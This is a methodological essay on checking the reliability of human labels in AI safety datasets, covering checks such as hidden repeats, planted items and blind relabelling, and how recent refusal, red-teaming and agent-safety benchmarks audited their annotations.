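Timestamps can show whether annotators had time to read the responses. At 250 words a minute, reading 100 responses of 300 words takes two hours. Someone who labelled all 100 in ten minutes cannot have read most of them in full. But an annotator who read them offline and entered the labels later would leave the same timestamps, and someone who left the page open during lunch would appear careful. Simmons and colleagues list timestamps among the standard checks for fabricated interviews, but as with match rates, a suspicious result is only a reason to look for the cause.

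If edit logs show that one annotator repeatedly changed a label to match the other's shortly after the other entered it, the two were probably not working separately. A log of copying and pasting may also reveal that someone pasted responses into a chatbot, though not if they photographed the screen with a phone.

Asking the annotators how they worked can also help. In Velutharambath and colleagues' survey, nine of the 44 researchers who had noticed model-written answers said workers had volunteered that they used an AI tool. An admission can make the other checks unnecessary, though a denial is weak evidence.

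### Checks that need more labels from the same annotators

Hidden repeats, in which an annotator unknowingly labels the same item again, are especially useful because they show the most agreement to expect from annotators who label separately. On average, two such annotators can't agree with each other more often than they agree with their own earlier labels, because whatever makes a person's label vary from day to day also makes it differ from someone else's.

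Suppose two annotators agree on all 100 items, but each changes 3 labels when relabeling 50 of them, a rate of 6%. If that is the true rate of change, the chance that they would independently agree on all 100 items is at most 0.2%. This estimate is rough because six changes in 100 repeated labels are also compatible with a true rate as low as 2.2%, which would raise the limit to about 10%. The comparison also assumes that the annotators did not get tired or learn a new rule between rounds.

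However, repeats don't detect a consistent misreading. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative".

Planted items with known labels reveal shared mistakes, which are stronger evidence of copying than shared correct labels. In *Data Fusion*, Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015) developed formulas for websites that copy facts from each other, and these formulas give the size of the difference. Suppose two annotators are each right on 90% of yes-or-no labels, all items are equally hard, and a copier would take 80% of their labels from the other annotator. A shared mistake is then 8.2 times as likely with copying as without it, while a shared correct label is only 1.09 times as likely. One shared mistake is about as strong evidence of copying as 25 shared correct labels.

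Planted items can also carry deliberately wrong suggestions. Dietz and colleagues propose rewarding annotators for catching such errors. This is a good way to keep people attentive in later work, but in a diagnosis of a finished study it would make annotators more careful than they were the first time. Showing the two annotators different suggestions for the same item is also useful, because annotators who follow the suggestions will then disagree, while those who copy from each other will still match.

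### Checks that need new people

In blind relabelling, people who had no part in the study label the items using only the rubric. They do not see the original labels, the model's name or any other hint about the expected answer.

The test would be more informative with a second group of outsiders who are given only a one-sentence definition of the label. If both groups match the original labels, the items were probably easy. If only the group with the rubric matches, the agreement probably came from the rubric. If neither group matches, the original annotators may have relied on something outside the rubric, such as unwritten agreements or a cue on the screen.

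*Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026) shows how much one new annotator can change agreement. Three experienced annotators all agreed on whether a text was stigmatising for 62% of items. In the next round, a new annotator worked with two returning ones, and all three agreed on 39%. The new annotator found stigma in 66.7% of items, while the other two found it in 30.0% and 24.7%. If all three labelled the same items, these rates limit full agreement to at most 58%.

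The newcomer applied a much lower threshold for stigma. The result doesn't show who was right, and a single newcomer might have needed more training. If several newcomers had differed from the experienced annotators in the same direction, it would be more likely that the experienced annotators shared an understanding that the rubric did not convey.

A check by outside labelers also needs enough items. If outsiders would disagree with the original labels on 5% of items, they must label 59 items to have a 95% chance of finding at least one disagreement.

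The next check tests whether annotators relied on surface cues. Researchers rewrite the rubric so that annotators have to make the underlying judgment. For example, they might replace "mark it as a refusal if it apologises" with "mark it as a refusal if it does not provide what the user asked for". They also remove headings that reveal where a prompt came from, then have new annotators label the items. If agreement falls sharply, the original agreement score depended on those cues.

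Whether that is a problem depends on what the label is for. Annotators should look for an apology if the label is "contains an apology", but an apology is a poor guide to whether the response is harmful. Agreement can also fall because the new rule is badly written, so researchers should test it on other items first.

The most expensive check is a panel recruited from groups that the original annotators did not represent. This check is best done after the outsider check, because if people from similar backgrounds can't reproduce the labels, the problem is probably the rubric or the procedure. If they can, but the new panel consistently disagrees with the labels for one kind of harm, a shared viewpoint among the original annotators is the better explanation. The panel needs several people from each group, or the researchers may mistake one person's opinion for a group's.

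### The checks applied to the refusal study

Li and colleagues report perfect scores on whether models complied with 100 harmful requests and why they refused 77 of them. Their paper contains enough information to begin several of these checks.

The 100 responses came from a set of 3,200, and the share of refusals in the sample (77%) is almost the same as in the full set. An LLM judge labeled only 3.75% of the full set as partial compliance, the class that probably has the most borderline cases. If the sample is similar, it contained about four such responses. Two coders who agreed on only 70% of partly compliant responses would still agree on all four about 24% of the time.

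The reasons for refusing are also unevenly spread. If the 77 refusals follow the rates in the full set, about 54 cite ethics, 18 give no reason, and only five cite the model's policies. Much of the perfect agreement on reasons may therefore come from distinguishing refusals that cite ethics from those that give no reason, which is fairly easy. This makes it more likely that easy items explain part of the agreement, but the exact counts would have to come from the labels.

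The coders also made 12 decisions about the wording of each of the 77 refusals, such as whether it contained an apology. They disagreed on 7 of these 924 decisions, or 0.8%. If a single consensus label had been entered for every decision, there would have been no disagreements, so these seven are good evidence against that explanation. They don't rule out dependence between the coders on the first two labels alone, but Li and colleagues say that the coders worked independently.

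If the coders had the same 0.8% chance of disagreeing on each compliance label and each reason, they would agree on all 177 of those labels about 26% of the time. At a 2.3% chance, the rate for the four wording decisions on which they did disagree, they would do so about 2% of the time. The 2% figure is probably too low, because it is based only on the decisions that turned out to be difficult. The 26% figure may be too high, because several of the wording features were rare and easy to rule out. The estimate therefore still depends on how hard the items were.

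The LLM judges can partly substitute for outsiders. On compliance, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had a κ of 0.873 with each other, and 0.857 and 0.848 with the human labels. The judges agreed with the human labels about as well as they agreed with each other, which suggests that the coders did not apply the compliance rule in some unusual way. Human outsiders would be most informative on whether a response presented another action as morally better, because the two coders agreed perfectly on this but the judges had a κ of only 0.408 with each other.

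Li and colleagues say they release their data and annotations. If the release includes each coder's first-round labels, anyone can calculate agreement by model, by kind of harm and by class, and examine the five responses on which GPT-5.5 disagreed with the humans about compliance. Timestamps would have to come from the coders' original files, if they kept any. Hidden repeats and planted items would require the two coders to label again, and by now they know the material well. Showing the coders wrong suggestions would reveal little, since nothing in the paper indicates that they saw suggestions when they did the original labeling.

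The most useful new test would have two people who did not work on the study label the same 100 responses with the codebook, and two others label them with only a short definition of each label. To test the reason labels, a third pair could use a codebook that asks for the main reason instead of the one closest to the refusal phrase. If those two disagreed mostly on refusals that give more than one reason, the distance rule would explain a good deal of the perfect agreement on reasons.

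## How red-teaming datasets audit their human labels, and what audits find

Research teams check their labels, but usually with only one or two of these methods. Red-teaming datasets especially need checks because the people who try to provoke a harmful response sometimes also judge whether they succeeded.

In the best-known early example, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues paid 324 American crowd workers to make Anthropic's models behave badly, and collected 38,961 attacks. At each turn, a worker saw two responses and picked the more harmful one. At the end of the conversation, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. The researchers left "harmful" undefined because they considered it too complex and subjective to define.

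About 50 workers produced roughly 80% of those attacks, or more than 600 each on average, so one person's idea of harm could determine hundreds of ratings. When reviewers later re-rated the success of some attacks, agreement was only poor to fair. The ratings are therefore weak evidence about any single conversation, but they are still useful for comparing models. Ganguli and colleagues assigned workers to models at random and didn't tell them which model they had, so a lenient worker would not systematically favour one model.

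Weak checking is common outside safety research too. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2024), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, examined 591 papers that introduced text datasets, 314 of which reported human annotation or validation. They rated most of the quality management good or excellent, but 30% subpar. Many papers gave an agreement score without interpreting it, or calculated agreement and error rates from too few items. Most teams settled disagreements by majority vote, and only three datasets used a statistical model that weights annotators by reliability.

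Klie and colleagues could judge only what the papers reported, so the work behind some of the 30% may have been careful but badly described. A reader deciding whether to trust the labels also has to rely on what the paper reports.

### Blind labels on a random sample

A recent audit came close to perfect agreement under good conditions. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) used LLM judges to label four models' responses to harmful requests written partly in Chinese or Spanish. The researchers then drew 185 of the 6,830 responses at random, five or six for each combination of model and language arrangement, and gave them to two human annotators. The annotators saw the original English request, the full response and the rubric, but not the model's name, the language arrangement or the judges' labels.

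Zhou and colleagues' two annotators agreed on whether the model had refused in 183 of 185 cases (κ = 0.946), which makes the perfect score in Li and colleagues' refusal study more believable. Two people who disagree at that rate would agree on 100 responses in a row about a third of the time. The comparison is rough, because the rubrics differ and both of Zhou and colleagues' annotators labeled 163 of the responses refusals. Still, they also agreed on 20 of the 22 responses that at least one of them did not label a refusal.

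The annotators agreed in 182 of 183 cases on whether the response gave unsafe help (κ = 0.963). Unlike the refusal figure, this one excludes two responses with an uncertain rating. Counting those two as disagreements would lower κ to about 0.89. Either choice is defensible, since "uncertain" is not the opposite of "safe", and Zhou and colleagues report the exclusion, so readers can decide for themselves.

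That left five labels to settle, two on refusal and three on unsafe help. The authors settled these themselves, although they had an interest in the result because they then used the final labels to test their judges. This made little difference here, since reversing both refusal decisions would have lowered the main judge's agreement with the final labels from 182 responses to 180 at worst. With 40 disputed labels instead of two, the authors' decisions could have determined how good the judge looked.

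Of the responses with a final human label of "safe", the main judge marked six unsafe and the second judge marked seven. The comparison counts all of these as judge errors, but both annotators may have missed something unsafe in some of them.

### Reopening labels on which people agreed

Most teams adjudicate only disputed labels. In a study with perfect agreement there are no disputes, so nobody takes a second look at anything.

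He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) dealt with part of this problem in *Guarding with Judgment*. They built a safety filter for requests that can combine text and images, and a benchmark to test it. Annotators decided whether to allow each request or proposed answer, add a warning, hold it for review until someone clarifies a missing fact, or refuse it. For example, if a user wants to lift a crate with a sling that is visibly frayed in the photo, the right action is to add a warning.

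The procedure had several steps:

1. Two people from a pool of five labelled each case without seeing each other's labels or any model's output.
2. A language model labelled the same case separately.
3. If the two people disagreed, or if they agreed and the model differed, the case went to adjudication.
4. A sixth person and a second model each proposed a label.
5. The three people from the pool who had not labelled the case voted between the proposals, without knowing which came from the model.

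The two people disagreed on 4,032 of 27,819 cases. The model's label differed from theirs on another 932 where they had agreed, so 4,964 cases went to adjudication. Ordinary adjudication would have accepted those 932 labels without review. Hiding who proposed each label was also a good precaution, because it kept voters from automatically accepting or rejecting the model's labels.

The paper's adjudication statistics count the cases sent for a vote but not the labels that changed. The voters could have overturned anywhere from none to all of the 932 labels, which make up 3.9% of those on which the two people had agreed. If the voters upheld nearly all of them, human agreement was a good sign that a label was right, at least among the labels this model flagged. If they overturned half, the unanimous labels that the model didn't flag would deserve a check as well.

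The procedure never rechecked the 22,855 labels on which the people and the model all agreed, so it would have missed any mistake they all made. If fresh reviewers examined a random 300 of these labels and overturned none, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%, or about 229 labels.

He and colleagues also publish a count of every kind of disagreement, which is unusual and very helpful. Overall agreement was 85.5%, but it varied a lot by action:

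| Action | At least one person chose it | Both chose it | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 17,591 | 15,344 | 87% |
| Refuse | 4,562 | 3,213 | 70% |
| Review | 3,752 | 2,256 | 60% |
| Warn | 5,946 | 2,974 | 50% |

When one person chose to warn, the other made the same choice only half the time. The paper's main text gives a higher figure, 91.0% agreement "between *warn* and *review*", which is correct but covers only cases in which both people chose one of those two middle options. It leaves out 3,432 cases in which one person chose to warn or review and the other chose to allow or refuse.

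Few disagreements were extreme. Only 82 were between allowing and refusing, compared with 1,468 between allowing and warning. Merging the four actions into two, going ahead (allow or warn) and holding back (review or refuse), raises agreement to 91.8% without changing anyone's judgment. People can therefore agree often on a two-way label and still disagree a good deal about what the model should have done.

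### Reviewing labels that are already there

A third approach is to have people review every label in a dataset before release. In *ATBench*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) did this for 1,000 records of AI agents using software tools to carry out tasks. Language models had generated the records from a plan that specified whether the agent would behave safely. For the unsafe records, the plan also specified where the risk came from, how the agent failed and what harm followed.

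Five graduate students from the author team, all of whom work on agent safety, checked the records. Two of them separately reviewed each record "and its labels", so they could see the existing labels, and a third settled disagreements. The reviewers changed only five of the 1,000 safe-or-unsafe verdicts, four from unsafe to safe and one from safe to unsafe. They also changed 165 of the finer labels (about 11%), in 129 unsafe records.

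Reviewing everything has a real advantage over sampling, because it can correct rare mistakes that a sample would probably miss. But reviewing with the labels in view carries the rubber-stamp risk that Dietz and colleagues warn of. ATBench allows a rough comparison with fresh labelling, because three other graduate students separately labelled 50 of the unsafe records using the same definitions:

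| Label | Changed by reviewers who saw it | Fresh labels that differed from the final label |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | 12.9% | 15.3% |
| Kind of failure | 13.5% | 32.7% |
| Real-world harm | 6.8% | 15.3% |

The fresh annotators disagreed with a third of the failure labels even after the reviewers had corrected them. The reviewers may have accepted the existing labels too readily. The 14 kinds of failure also have similar definitions, so a record may fit more than one, and a reviewer could reasonably leave any fitting label in place. The researchers conclude that the boundaries between these categories are hard to draw.

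The fresh labels can't settle this, partly because the study compares each of the three students only with the final labels. It doesn't report how often the students agreed with each other, although it calls the exercise an agreement study. On the kind of failure, one student matched 35 of the 50 final labels and another matched 36, so those two could have agreed with each other on anywhere from 21 to 49 records. The final labels are probably at fault if the students mostly agreed with each other, and the categories are if they mostly disagreed.

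Nobody relabelled the safe-or-unsafe verdicts in this way. Gemini 3 Flash, the most accurate model in the evaluation, matched 76.4% of them. Its verdicts differed from the benchmark's on 236 records, while the reviewers had changed only five. Most of the 236 are probably the model's mistakes, but they would still be a good place to start a blind check, along with a random sample of the other records so that the check didn't only move labels towards the model's.

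### When fresh labels disagree with the old ones

Relabelling an existing dataset can expose mistakes that its original annotators shared. The share of labels that change measures the dataset's error rate only if the new labels are right.

In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues had six university students relabel prompts from WildGuardMix, a public dataset for training safety classifiers. The students first labelled 30 prompts together as a pilot. In the main round, they wrote one sentence on what the user wanted from each prompt and then rated the prompt's harm, without seeing the original label. The resulting dataset, AIMS, covers 1,275 prompts.

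The new labels matched the old ones on 72.5% of prompts. Another 15.2% changed from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. Changes from safe to harmful were more common among adversarial prompts, which disguise what the user wants, for instance as part of a story. They made up 18.7% of adversarial prompts and 7.0% of the others. (The paper calls these shares of the prompts originally marked safe, but they average out to the overall 15.2% only if they are shares of all prompts in each group.)

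Ferrao and colleagues suggest that the disguise fooled automated labelling more than it fooled people. That is plausible, but the task may also have contributed to the difference, because people who have just written down what they think a user really wants may be quicker to see a bad purpose in a strange story.

The researchers deliberately chose prompts on which classifiers trained on WildGuardMix were unsure, so the 27.5% of labels that changed is not an error rate for that dataset. The students also found these prompts hard, with a κ of 0.55 on those that more than one student labelled. If safe and harmful labels were about equally common, the students agreed with each other on roughly 78% of those prompts, only a little more often than they agreed with the old labels.

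In a simple model, every prompt has one right label and everyone's mistakes are independent. The students' disagreements with each other would then imply that each was wrong on about 13% of prompts, and their disagreements with WildGuardMix would imply that the old labels were wrong on about 20%. The new labels would be better overall, but when the two conflicted, the new label would still be wrong nearly 40% of the time.

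The assumptions are too simple, especially for disguised prompts, which may mislead several people in the same way. Some prompts may have no right label. One of the paper's examples of a "completely harmful" prompt asks for an insult for someone with a hairy back, and many people would call that rude but harmless.

A similar case comes from an audit of labels about permission instead of harm. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines which pieces of information an AI agent may rely on when it chooses an action. If a user asks an agent to email Alice, the agent may take her address from a current directory entry, but not from an old note. The researchers labelled everything themselves, and sensibly declined to treat their agreement with each other as evidence that the labels were reliable.

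Three outside annotators relabeled 2,400 items without seeing the original labels, the model results or each other's decisions. Their consensus matched 78.9% of the authors' labels, and any two of them agreed on about 78% of items. A majority vote removes some individual slips, so the consensus should have matched the authors somewhat more often than two annotators matched each other. The authors may therefore have applied the rules a little differently from the outside annotators.

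Liao and colleagues rightly call the 78.9% descriptive and say it is not an estimate of accuracy. But they kept their own labels for the main results and used the outsiders' labels only to repeat a secondary analysis, so readers can't tell whether the main results would have been much the same with the outsiders' labels.

### When models do the auditing

Human relabelling is slow, so some researchers now have language models look for mistakes. The number of mistakes found depends heavily on how many models have to agree.

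In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) searched for wrong labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of paired responses in which a person marked one as better. For each pair, they measured how much showing a language model a similar pair as an example raised or lowered the probability it gave to the person's choice. They flagged the 450 pairs with the most unusual results in the test set of 8,552. Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared each flagged pair with the similar pair that contradicted it most and judged whether either label was wrong.

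Gemini confirmed 191 errors. Song and colleagues repeated the comparisons with Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8. At least two of the three models confirmed 118 errors, and all three confirmed only 38. The share of wrong labels found in the test set is 2.2% if Gemini's confirmation is enough and 0.4% if all three models must agree. Song and colleagues say the models differ mainly in how strict they are about calling a label wrong.

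Neither number is an estimate of all the errors in the test set. Gemini also marked the label as wrong in 18.4% of randomly chosen pairs, compared with 31.5% of the flagged ones. If the 18.4% is accurate, the whole test set has more than 1,500 wrong labels, most of them outside the flagged group. No one collected new human labels, so the study can't show whether there are that many errors or Gemini marks too many labels as wrong.

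The three models' unanimity makes the 38 errors more credible, but models can share a bias, as people can. When Song and colleagues tested other models on the same 38 cases, those models also rejected the human label 87% to 95% of the time. This could happen because the labels are wrong or because language models in general prefer a kind of response that the original annotators disliked. Song and colleagues acknowledge that shared preferences may explain part of the result.

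To choose between two sets of labels without trusting either, researchers can train a model on each and test both models on other data. Song and colleagues reversed or deleted the suspect labels in their training data, and a model trained on the result matched 68.96% of the original, uncorrected test labels, compared with 68.45% for a model trained on the original data. Because the test labels were unchanged, the gain can't come from altering the test to suit the auditor. Ferrao and colleagues made a similar comparison on other datasets, where the new labels raised F1 from 0.800 to 0.811. Both gains suggest that the new labels are better overall, but they are small and don't show that any individual correction was right. Song and colleagues also got most of their improvement without consulting an auditing model, reaching 68.79% by deleting every flagged training pair except a few rare ones.

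### Mistakes that come with a reused dataset

HH-RLHF's labels are also easy to misread, and correcting wrong choices would not fix this. Annotators had to choose the less harmful of two responses, even when both were harmful. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* sorted about 4,200 of the responses that annotators had chosen as less harmful. Only 11.8% were acceptable, meaning the model declined for safety reasons or explained the problem. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed, for example by repeating the question or producing nonsense, and 43.7% were harmful.

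These shares are approximate because the researchers' own labels were only moderately consistent. But even if every comparison were accurate and the annotators agreed on every pair, the comparisons would still mislead someone who later used the preferred responses as examples of safe behaviour.

As in the work of Ganguli and colleagues, the people who wrote the prompts had no definition of harm to follow. Some of the prompts are also odd, such as one about what the model would write if it were eating alphabet soup, while others are about violent crimes. The dataset has no severity label, so a team that reuses it gives both kinds of prompt the same weight unless it adds one.

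Zhou and colleagues found a plainer mistake in data they had reused. Their harmful requests came from their own earlier study, which had sorted them into broad categories. Of the 45 copyright requests in their sample, 44 were under "physical harm". They kept the original sample but reported results by the source datasets' categories instead, and warned readers not to rely on the earlier study's categories. The two annotators' high agreement on refusal could not have revealed this mistake, because nobody had asked them about the categories.

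Reuse can also spread labels that nobody has rechecked. He and colleagues trained their filter on 20,126 carefully labelled cases and another 59,748 that kept the labels of their source datasets. They gave the second group much less weight in training and say clearly which cases belong to it. The careful procedure used for the first group may not have covered the second.

### What a dataset should disclose

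Klie and colleagues found several published templates for describing a dataset, such as datasheets and data cards, but no checklist for managing annotation quality overall. The templates focus on topics such as bias, annotators' backgrounds and intended use. Klie and colleagues also found no explicit recommendations on managing annotation quality in two large standards projects for language data, one of them a committee of the International Organization for Standardization.

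The table below lists what readers need to judge a high agreement score. Its last column shows which of the five 2026 audits by human annotators reported each item.

| What to disclose | Why it matters | Supplied by |
|---|---|---|
| The definition of each label | shows what the annotators agreed about | all five |
| How the team chose the items | shows whether the score applies to ordinary or difficult items | all five |
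| What annotators could see | reveals possible leaks and anchoring | all five |
| Who the annotators were and whether they worked on the study | helps to identify shared knowledge or bias | ATBench, Ferrao and colleagues, Liao and colleagues |
| Agreement before adjudication, with counts for every pair of labels | lets readers calculate any coefficient and find the weak classes | Zhou and colleagues, He and colleagues |
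| How many items the team removed or marked uncertain | shows how much the score depends on leaving out hard cases | Zhou and colleagues, Ferrao and colleagues |
| Who settled disputes, and whether they knew whose label was whose | shows whether the deciders could favour one side | He and colleagues; Zhou and colleagues and Liao and colleagues say who but not whether they knew |
| How many unanimous labels someone rechecked, and how many changed | gives evidence about shared mistakes | He and colleagues give only the number rechecked |
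| Which labels come from an older dataset | warns readers about inherited mistakes | Zhou and colleagues, He and colleagues, Ferrao and colleagues |
| Each annotator's original labels | allows others to repeat the analysis | Zhou and colleagues, Liao and colleagues |

Releasing the original labels probably adds the most value for the least work, because the team already has them. Readers can then calculate agreement for each class, see whether one annotator was consistently stricter and look at the disputed items themselves. Rechecking unanimous labels takes more work, but all the labels in a study with perfect agreement are unanimous.
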